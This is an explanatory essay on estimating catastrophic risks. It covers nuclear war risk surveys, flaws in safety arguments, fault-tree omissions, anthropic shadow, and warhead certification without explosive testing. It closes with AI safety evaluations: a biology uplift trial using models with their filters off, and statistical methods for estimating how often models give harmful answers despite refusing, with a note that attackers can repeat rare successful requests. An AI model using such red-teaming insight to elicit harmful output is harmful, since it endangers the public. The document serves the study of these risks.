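The leaders of nuclear-armed states also react to one another, and no nuclear war between two such states has ever happened. Experts have still estimated the risk in surveys. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar asked specialists in weapons proliferation for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and their average answer was 29 percent. No attack took place, which was the more likely outcome even if 29 percent was right. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance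 of a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among experts and 1 percent among forecasters with strong records on other questions. Those records come from predicting more ordinary events over much shorter periods, so they do not establish which group's estimate is more accurate.

Congress asked the National Academies to study how the US government assesses the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. The first report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), examined the methods using unclassified information. For the second, published under the same title in 2024, the committee held classified meetings over seven months. It found many analyses of narrow questions, such as an adversary's intentions or the security of nuclear material, but few of the overall risk of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism.

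Most of the officials the National Academies heard from relied on intelligence reports and their own judgement. The National Academies consider this approach well suited to urgent decisions because leaders can reach a view quickly. But it is open to bias and groupthink, and it usually draws on few experts, who may overlook some possible outcomes.

The reports cover only part of the problem. Whether deterrence fails depends on what both sides do, but under long-standing oversight rules, US intelligence agencies study foreign threats and do not analyse how adversaries would respond to American plans. The bioterrorism assessment had the same gap, since it did not account for how a defence would change the attacker's choice.

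Officials often plan around the worst case or the most likely one. The committee recommended examining a much wider set of scenarios and how events in them depend on one another. This can reveal options and dangerous sequences of events that officials had overlooked, even if nobody can assign probabilities to the scenarios. Expert judgement is more reliable for this purpose than for estimating the yearly probability of nuclear war, because other specialists can check whether a proposed sequence of events is plausible and add missing ones.

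One tool addresses the risk of nuclear war directly. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, uses it to assess the risk of "strategic deterrence failure" for each nuclear-armed adversary. The command updates these qualitative assessments daily, and staff briefed the president on them at least twice early in the crisis over Ukraine. The National Academies found that military planning documents limit the tool to threats that named adversaries pose to vital US interests. It therefore leaves out accidental or inadvertent launches, including those triggered by a false alarm, as well as small conflicts and new technologies such as AI.

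The Defense Department's official models of consequences are also narrow. Its Defense Threat Reduction Agency concentrates on immediate effects that matter to military operations, chiefly blast and some fallout, and on whether troops could still carry out their missions. It has models for the spread of dust and fire, but its estimates exclude political, economic and social collapse, as well as climate effects, which the National Academies examined separately in 2025. Even its coverage of blast injuries is incomplete. At Hiroshima and Nagasaki, windows broke over an area nearly 16 times the area of serious structural damage, but Cold War planners generally ignored glass injuries because these had little military importance.

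The agency's modellers told the committee that nobody had required them to fill most of these gaps. Before using conventional weapons, the US military must produce a written estimate of the harm to civilians and their property. The committee found that the corresponding requirement for nuclear weapons was narrower.

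## Errors in the calculation itself and scenarios left out

The US military's models of nuclear war leave out effects that its own staff can identify. Other estimates contain mistakes that nobody has noticed, and these matter most when the estimated risk is very small. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) proposes a way to allow for such mistakes.

They begin from the fact that a report can only give the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The writers can allow for errors in parts of the argument. To allow for an error in the whole, they would need a further argument, which might also be wrong. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The report gives P(X | A), but a government deciding whether to permit an experiment needs P(X). The two are related by

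P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

This follows from the rules of probability. The debatable premises are that the chance of a flaw, P(not A), and the risk if there is a flaw, P(X | not A), are both large enough to matter.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe unlikely, and again says one in a thousand. Then

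P(X) ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of this comes from the second term, so a smaller claimed risk would make no difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Mangano, who co-wrote the study of stable black holes at the LHC, spoke at Oxford of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. With the same chance of a flaw, that also becomes one in a million. So does Bethe's claim that igniting the atmosphere was impossible.

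The correction hardly matters for larger risks. Adding one in a million to WASH-1400's core damage frequency of one in 20,000 raises it by 2 percent, while adding the same amount to the probability of the study's worst accident, about one in a billion, raises it a thousandfold.

### How often scientific arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The theory is the general background knowledge, such as the law of gravity. The model applies the theory to the case, for example by choosing which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations, then

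P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the question. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes although relativity has replaced it.

Theory, model and calculation have each failed in serious work. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because he did not know about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. The designers of Castle Bravo had an adequate theory, but their model treated most of the lithium as inert. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error in which one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

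The usual division into parameter and model uncertainty omits mistakes in the calculation itself. It helps to treat these separately from flaws in the model because the remedies differ. A second team that repeats a calculation with the same model may catch a wrong unit but will not catch a missing reaction.

Nobody has reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and his co-authors used error rates from other fields. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about one paper in 16,000. One statistical model implied a rate between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospitals, about 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations involved a wrong dose, even though patients' lives could depend on the right dose. Roughly 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*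 contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

These figures are only a rough guide to the chance of error in a physicist's safety report. Many of the errors were trivial, and a rounding mistake rarely reverses a conclusion. But journals retract only papers whose faults someone has noticed, so retractions undercount flawed papers. One in a thousand therefore seems a fair guess for the chance of an error in a short argument, though it is probably too low for a long one. The argument in Dar and colleagues' paper on strangelets has about 30 steps. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3 percent. If the chance per step is one in 1,000, the total is 3 percent.

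### Objections to the correction

The least certain number in the formula is the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and his colleagues admit they have very little idea what it should be for the LHC. The table shows how much this number matters when the reported risk is one in a billion.

| Chance of a flaw | Total if the risk given a flaw is 1 in 10 | If it is 1 in 1,000 | If it is 1 in a million |
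|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 910 million |

The totals differ by a factor of about 900,000, so the formula cannot give a best estimate unless someone can defend a value for the risk of catastrophe given a flaw. Ord and his colleagues instead used the formula to ask how low that risk would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable if society tolerated 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive and a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw, it would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and wanted more analysis before anyone relied on the safety report alone.

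A flaw in the argument that a collider is safe does not make the collider dangerous. LA-602 overlooked the bomb's own neutrons, and air still could not burn. The formula already allows for this, since in the worked example 999 out of 1,000 flawed arguments are harmless. The missing number is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, and readers should base it on what they would have believed without the argument. For strangelets, that includes the theoretical reasons to doubt that a collider could make them, provided the flaw does not affect those reasons too. So 0.15 percent may be easier to justify than Ord and his colleagues implied, but it still needs a supporting argument.

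The possibility of a flaw in the calculation should raise a risk estimate of one in a billion, because the true value could be much higher but hardly any lower. By the same reasoning, it should lower an estimate very close to certainty. An estimate in the middle of the range, such as the amount of soot from a regional war, could be wrong in either direction, so the possibility of a flaw is not by itself a reason to raise it.

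Any argument might be flawed, including one added to check another, so some doubt always remains. A second argument can still reduce it, by the same arithmetic as for the two backup generators. Suppose two arguments each support a risk of one in a billion and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail with a probability of one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. If one flaw in ten would affect both arguments, perhaps because they use the same measurements, both fail with a probability of about one in 10,000. The total risk is then about one in ten million, some 50 times higher than with independent flaws.

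Ord and his colleagues praise the LHC black-hole study for combining three arguments, based on evaporation, electric charge and the survival of old stars. The collider could be dangerous only if all three failed.

Critics also worry that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. The reply is that nobody knows of any way it could, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection about tiny probabilities by pointing out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Neither reply fully settles the collider case, because some theories did describe a way a disaster could happen, but most physicists thought it very unlikely.

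Ord and his colleagues also applied the formula to their own approach. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that their approach is wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion is correct, and a 10 percent chance that one in a million is correct. The combined estimate is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### How people judge an incomplete list

A missing scenario is a flaw in the model, so checking the arithmetic won't reveal it. People also tend to underestimate how much a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems.

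One group of students saw the full tree and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six main branches removed. If these two groups had allowed for the missing causes, they would have added those causes' share to "other". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results for the students and for professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience.

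| Who judged, and what was removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if fully adjusted | "Other" as judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students; battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students gave most of the missing share to the causes still listed. For example, when the starting system, ignition and mischief were left out, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent. In a second study, people who saw a shortened fault tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore lower the estimated probability of any failure, as well as distort the shares given to individual causes.

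Slovic and his colleagues seem too harsh in describing the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. On the same shortened tree, the students moved about a sixth of the missing share to "other" and the mechanics about two fifths. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject adjusted better, though still not enough. The two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people, so the exact difference is uncertain.

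The experiment also had no count of real starting failures, so the "fully adjusted" figures are the opinions of people who saw the whole tree. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested whether the effect arises because listed causes come to mind more easily, because the categories are ambiguous, or because people find the tree credible as it stands. Trusting the tree is sensible for someone who has just received it from an apparent expert, but that reason doesn't apply to the analyst who drew it.

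Kaplan and Garrick wanted analysts to assign a separate probability to unlisted scenarios. The mechanics' results suggest that even experienced analysts would set it too low. The reactor record also suggests this, since the estimate by Benjamin and colleagues implies that the calculation left out 75 to 90 percent of the total risk in 1975.

### Why scenarios go missing

Omissions have different causes, and analysts can look for some of them systematically. Slovic and his colleagues describe the last three examples in the table.

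| Kind of omission | Example | How someone might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded by mandate | Congress kept fallout out of the National Academies' review of nuclear war | Read the terms of reference |
| Fixed by an outdated assumption | The AEC assumed that containments would hold, even as reactors grew larger | Recheck old assumptions when a design changes |
| Hidden by assumed independence | One fire at Browns Ferry damaged all five emergency core cooling systems | Trace shared cables, supplies and staff |
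| Dependent on human choice | Levees encourage people to build on flood plains, which raises average yearly losses | Study how people respond to the safeguard |
| Unimagined | Use of the insecticide DDT became widespread before scientists had considered its side effects | Investigate surprises and near misses |

A careful analyst at the time could catch all but the last kind. The omission of fallout is deliberate, and it does no harm if readers add the missing deaths from another source. It misleads readers when someone quotes the partial figure as the whole effect of a war.

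Ord and his colleagues recommend using two teams, one to assess the risk as objectively as possible and the other to argue that the danger is real. The teams criticize each other's work over several rounds. Ord and his colleagues also recommend that other researchers repeat the calculations, and that analysts compare a model's predictions for smaller, more common accidents with the record of past accidents. They say such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, but they give no data for this. An opposing team looks most useful against outdated assumptions and assumed independence, because its members have a reason to search for them. If both teams have the same training, they may miss the same errors.

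### When survival is part of the evidence

A record of past disasters can include only those that left someone alive to read it. This does not affect counts of reactor meltdowns, which people survive, but it might matter for events that would have ended all human life. The record contains no such events partly because we are here to read it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) therefore argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on past frequencies understate the rate of catastrophes that destroy observers.

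One of their examples uses a planet on which a huge volcanic eruption has a one-in-two chance of happening in each period, and life has a one-in-ten chance of surviving each eruption. A period passes without an eruption with probability 0.5, and with an eruption that life survives with probability 0.05. Among the periods that life gets through, the share with an eruption is

0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11.

Survivors will typically find about one eruption in every 11 periods, although the true chance is 5.5 times higher.

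Five years earlier, Tegmark and Bostrom had raised the same concern about collider disasters in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). They thought the Earth's survival did not even rule out a typical region of space being sterilized every 10,000 years. To avoid this problem, they looked for objects whose destruction would not have killed us. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has become a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Astronomers also see planets passing in front of other stars, and they see many stars more than ten billion years old.

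We could not see a change in the vacuum before it reached us, because it would spread at the speed of light. For this case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such changes happen once every τ years on average, the chance that a region survives to time *t* is e^(−*t*/τ), so when τ is short, nearly all observers live on planets that formed early. They combined this with an estimate of when habitable planets formed, and found that if τ were below 1.1 billion years, an observer would have less than a one-in-1,000 chance of living on a planet that formed as late as ours.

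"Is a Doomsday Catastrophe Likely?" (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) concluded that natural catastrophes sterilize a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven panel's work suggested that nature causes the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as a collider does, so the paper put the yearly risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹². This bound does not cover nuclear war or engineered germs, which have no natural counterpart.

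Kent soon corrected the argument in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005), pointing out that an asteroid or a strangelet can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. If such events happen at a constant rate, early and late planets are equally likely to survive for a given time, so the Earth's late formation is not evidence about the rate. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date only for a change in the vacuum. Kent also objected to the factor of 1,000, because on the Brookhaven panel's most cautious assumptions it was only 10, which would weaken the bound to 10⁻¹⁰.

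Ord and his colleagues cite the neglect of observer selection as a proven flaw in the Brookhaven safety case, and note that the collider had run for five years before anyone corrected the flaw. Whether this was a flaw is now disputed. Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the supposed bias does not exist. A 2022 forum essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had also concluded that the simple estimate, which ignores observer selection, is probably sound.

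Thomas accepts that survivors of a dangerous planet see unusually few eruptions. But long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel. Suppose the record shows *k* eruptions in *n* periods, all of which life survived. If the chance of an eruption is *p* and the chance of surviving one is *q*, the probability of that record is proportional to

*p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ *q*ᵏ.

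The last factor does not contain *p*, so it does not affect which value of *p* fits best. The best fit is *k*/*n*, as it would be for a coin. One eruption in 11 periods is about 72 times more likely if the chance is one in 11 than if it is one in two. The correction of 5.5 would be right for someone who already knew the chance was one in two and wanted to predict what survivors would see.

Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She can study the Earth's record and draw the ordinary conclusion from it. A person on Earth has the same record, and he sees no reason why living there should change the estimate.

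The disagreement is about whether to count survival as evidence or take it for granted. Thomas counts it, which seems right, because people learned from fossils and rocks how long life has lasted and could not have known it in advance. He also assumes that people should match their confidence to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers will exist. He acknowledges that philosophers disagree about this assumption.

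Whether survival counts as evidence makes little practical difference to estimates of the risk from a change in the vacuum. Tegmark and Bostrom's method gives an average interval of at least 2.5 billion years with 95 percent confidence, while counting the universe's whole survival gives 4.5 billion. The question matters much more for the natural risk to our own species. If humans faced a yearly extinction risk of 7 in 100,000, they would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. Their survival is therefore strong evidence of a lower risk if it counts, but it is no evidence if intelligent observers need 200,000 years to develop and their existence is taken for granted.

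Even if Thomas is right, a short record is weak evidence. In the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, there has been no nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states. If the risk had been constant, the rule of three would only put it below about 4 percent per year.

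## Testing parts instead of the whole, from warheads to AI models

The United States carried out its last nuclear test, Divider, under the Nevada desert on 23 September 1992. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the test, it was the country's 1,030th. The government still needs to know whether its warheads would work, so engineers test the parts and infer how a complete warhead would behave. Companies and governments reason in a similar way about AI models. They test a model's abilities separately and use the results to judge whether it could help cause a disaster.

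### Certifying warheads without exploding them

In a modern warhead, conventional explosives squeeze a plutonium core, called a pit, until a fission chain reaction begins. This first stage, the primary, releases enough energy to set off a second stage, which supplies most of the yield. Engineers can study many of these steps separately. In a subcritical experiment, they compress plutonium with explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and X-ray the metal as it moves. At the Livermore laboratory, a laser system heats and compresses small targets to briefly reproduce some of the conditions inside an exploding weapon. Supercomputers simulate the whole sequence. Reporter.gr's *Η επιστροφή της πυρηνικής ρητορικής*, a Greek summary of New York Times reporting, puts the cost of the programme at about $25 billion a year.

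Designers can compare these simulations with full-scale results, which nobody can do for nuclear winter. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence* describes a classified library of tens of millions of records, including data from past tests, and calls it the starting point for each year's assessment. If a program reproduces the yields of old tests, designers have good reason to trust it for weapons close to the ones tested, but less reason to trust it for parts that have aged for decades or been replaced since.

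The U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress* requires the heads of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command to assess every type of warhead each year. Sandia Lab News (2025) reports that three independent teams also make assessments at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts. In May 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a Senate committee that the laboratory heads and the commander had again certified the weapons as reliable. *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, a report of the hearing by the Russian state news agency TASS, adds that the government runs more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year.

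Whether this continues is partly a political question. In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. The following March, a State Department official told senators that the government had not decided what kind of tests to hold, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. Wright said there was no technical need for an explosion, though the president might want one for other reasons.

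### Margin and uncertainty

In 2001 the laboratories began to organize their evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* presented it as a common framework for Livermore and Los Alamos, where Goodwin and Juzaitis, who wrote the paper, were associate directors. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the method in 2004. QMU breaks a warhead's operation into "gates", each of which the weapon must pass for the next step to work. For example, the primary must reach a minimum yield to set off the second stage.

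The margin *M* at a gate is the distance between the expected value and the minimum required. The uncertainty *U* is the combined doubt about both. Take an invented primary with an expected yield of 10 units and a required minimum of 7, so that *M* = 3. Measurements contribute an uncertainty of 1.2, and specialists judge that changes since the last tests contribute another 0.9. If the two are independent,

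*U* = √(1.2² + 0.9²) = 1.5,

and *M*/*U* = 2. A ratio well above one suggests that the gate is safe, and a ratio near one means that the weapon might fail.

The main criticism concerns *U*. According to the National Academies, the method uses non-nuclear and subcritical experiments, data from past tests, and expert judgement. If the specialists in the example should have said 1.6 instead of 0.9, *U* rises to 2 and the ratio falls to 1.5, even though the weapon is the same. Their judgement is hard to check because it covers the changes that nobody has tested at full scale.

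The ratio is also not a probability. If errors follow a bell curve, a ratio of 2 means the weapon fails at this gate about one time in 44 when *U* is one standard deviation, but about one time in 32,000 when *U* is two. Ratios from different laboratories are therefore comparable only if the laboratories define uncertainty in the same way. They were still working on this when the National Academies reviewed the method in 2009. Livermore told the reviewers that applying QMU to the W80 warhead was helping it develop consistent definitions of uncertainty and of the minimum primary yield.

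### How long plutonium cores last

The estimated lifetime of a pit depends on margin and uncertainty. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) defines the lifetime as the point at which ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin, which differs between weapons. In the invented example, suppose ageing lowers the expected yield by 0.03 units a year and the laboratories will not accept a ratio of margin to uncertainty below one. The estimated lifetime is then 50 years if *U* = 1.5, but only 33 years if *U* = 2. Better measurements can therefore lengthen the estimated lifetime by reducing *U*, even if the metal ages at the same rate.

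Plutonium ages because it is radioactive. Only about a quarter of one percent of plutonium-239 decays in 85 years, but each decay knocks many atoms out of place and leaves helium in the metal. Some of the displaced atoms settle back, which repairs part of the damage. The laboratories measure plutonium from old weapons and artificially aged samples to see how older pits will behave.

These measurements lengthened the official estimate of pit lifetime. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, gives the previously accepted lifetime as 45 years. In 2006 the laboratories concluded that most pits would last at least 85 years. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced at the time that JASON had reviewed their work and found that most types had credible lifetimes of at least 100 years. The agency was proposing or already making changes for the types that fell short. In 2008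 the secretaries of energy and defense signed a memo that gave a minimum lifetime of 85 to 100 years.

The difference matters because replacing pits is slow and expensive. Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores* calculates that with an 85-year lifetime, the oldest pits will not need replacing before 2063. With a 45-year lifetime, the same calculation gives a date of about 2023. The US plans to make 80 new pits a year at two sites, and the NNSA's provisional cost estimate for one of the sites is $25 billion.

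Later evidence was more mixed. Before 2010, tests on plutonium as old as the stockpile's had shown no loss of the properties that matter to a weapon. After 2010, some effects of ageing began to appear, and in 2021 the NNSA started a ten-year research plan. Liang (2026) recounts in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* that JASON urged the government in 2019 to resume pit production "expeditiously". In March 2026, JASON reported that the plutonium is ageing slowly and that the changes do not cast doubt on present performance.

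The public summary of the 2026 review gives no new lifetime, and the NNSA has withheld the full report. The laboratories expect to finish a new assessment of each weapon by fiscal year 2030. JASON still wants the government to be able to make pits in case ageing becomes a problem. It also warns that some statistical studies of old data are "multivariate, difficult, and risky", because the original experiments were not designed to detect ageing. Even records of full-scale tests may therefore be a poor guide to problems the tests were not meant to study.

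### A laboratory trial of AI assistance

Tests of AI models are also tests of parts. Researchers can test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon by asking it written questions about laboratory work, but a good written answer may not help a beginner in the lab. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomized trial of this question. The trial measured uplift, which is how much using AI increases a person's chance of completing a task.

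Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory near Boston. Using a harmless virus, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' filters for dangerous requests switched off. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

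The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Core completion assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core completion forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |

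The differences in core completion and on the single tasks could easily be due to chance. But for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the group with AI models. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. It estimated an uplift of 1.4 times for a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 86 percent probability that AI helped at all.

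So the trial is evidence against a very large uplift, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Experts and superforecasters wrongly expected AI to more than double the completion rate, and they also overestimated how well beginners would do without it. The trial gave researchers a rare chance to compare expert judgement about AI misuse with a measured result.

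Participants may also have used the models poorly. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded a picture to a model. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences or materials, and beginners had trouble noticing these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But heavier use did not predict success at growing cells, so persuading people to ask more questions might not have changed much.

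The tasks were easier than a real project in some ways, because the laboratory was already equipped, some steps were simplified, and nobody had to join the tasks into one continuous process. But a real attacker could have other advantages, such as more time, expert help or specialized AI tools. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and by October 2026 developers had released several generations of more capable ones. The result therefore cannot show that current models give little uplift. It does show that high scores on written biology tests did not lead to large gains for these beginners, so analysts should not assume they will. A new trial could measure the uplift from current models, preferably with more participants, better training and a core sequence that more of them can finish.

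### Network attacks and long tasks

Software tests can join the steps more cheaply. In April and May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a simulated attack on a computer network. An attacker must complete the steps in order because later ones depend on access gained earlier. A model that completes the attack has therefore shown more than a model that solves the same steps as separate exercises.

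The simulation had no human defenders. On a real network, staff might notice an intruder, cut off a stolen account or disconnect a machine. Success in an undefended simulation shows that a model can carry out the technical sequence, but not how often it would succeed against people who respond. Failure can also mislead, because the model might succeed later with better instructions or more computing time.

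METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures a more general ability. It gives a model tasks that skilled people have been timed doing, and estimates the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the horizon, testers need enough long tasks on which the model often fails. When the strongest models complete most of the longest tasks, testers can tell that the horizon is long but not how long.

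A developer can use a test to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability only while the model fails that test. Once the model passes, the developer needs a harder test or a different argument, such as evidence that safeguards work. Harder tests take longer to build because people must first complete the tasks to set baseline times.

### Estimating behaviour too rare to see

The risk depends on how often a model gives dangerous instructions as well as whether it can. A model that is able to give them may almost always refuse. If each of a million requests a day has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the model gives one such answer a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63 percent. A test with a few thousand requests would probably show none.

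Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models the same 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around their safety training. For each request, they first recorded the answer each model produced by always choosing the most likely next word, and then 10,000 randomly varied answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | With at least one in 10,000 tries |
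|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A refusal is often just the most likely of several possible answers. The chance that a given request produces a harmful answer is its elicitation probability. A developer can learn much more by measuring these probabilities than by counting failures, because two requests that were both refused may differ a thousandfold in risk.

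Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to predict the worst request in a much larger set. They relied on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For each request with elicitation probability *p*, they calculated a score

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*),

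which rises as *p* rises. If ψ is the score that only one request in *n* exceeds, then for large *n* the relation is approximately a straight line:

ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*.

They fitted *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended the line.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one request in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The line through these two points has *a* ≈ −5.7 and *b* ≈ −19.5. When *n* grew tenfold, the probability rose from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrank to two thirds of its size. The forecast is based on the assumption that the exponent will shrink by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

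| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the worst request | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 requests would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But among 100,000 requests there should be one that works about once in 60 tries, and an attacker who found it could keep repeating it until it worked. The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the second measurement had been one in 20,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 requests would be about one in 160 instead of one in 60.

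Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from the model but misses other wordings. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of tests, 72 percent were. The method underestimated the true value 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

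These checks covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, while companies' models answer billions of requests. The checks also assumed that test requests and later requests came from the same source. Attackers will break that assumption, since they can study the model and change their wording. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording could change a request's elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude.

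Their own method addresses the cost of taking so many samples. They altered the model's internal calculations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers often, and then corrected for the change. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it. If 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each was 5,000 times more likely there than in the original, the estimate for the original is

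(250/500) × (1/5,000) = 1/10,000.

This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It works only if the unsafe version produces the kinds of harmful answer that the original would give. If the original has a rare failure that the unsafe version hardly ever shows, the estimate will probably be too low.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, looked for a way to estimate the probability of failures that no search can find. They studied the chance that a model ranks a particular word, or piece of a word, as the most likely to come next. Their alternative to searching uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. One version splits each activation into two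 components and recombines components from different texts. A thousand texts then provide a million combinations, some of which may produce the rare output even if none of the texts did.

The recombination assumes that the two components are independent, which they may not be. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this assumption mainly made the estimates for rare outputs too high. In reactor studies, it usually made estimates too low. The search-based methods had a worse fault, because they estimated an output's probability as zero when they found no text that produced it.

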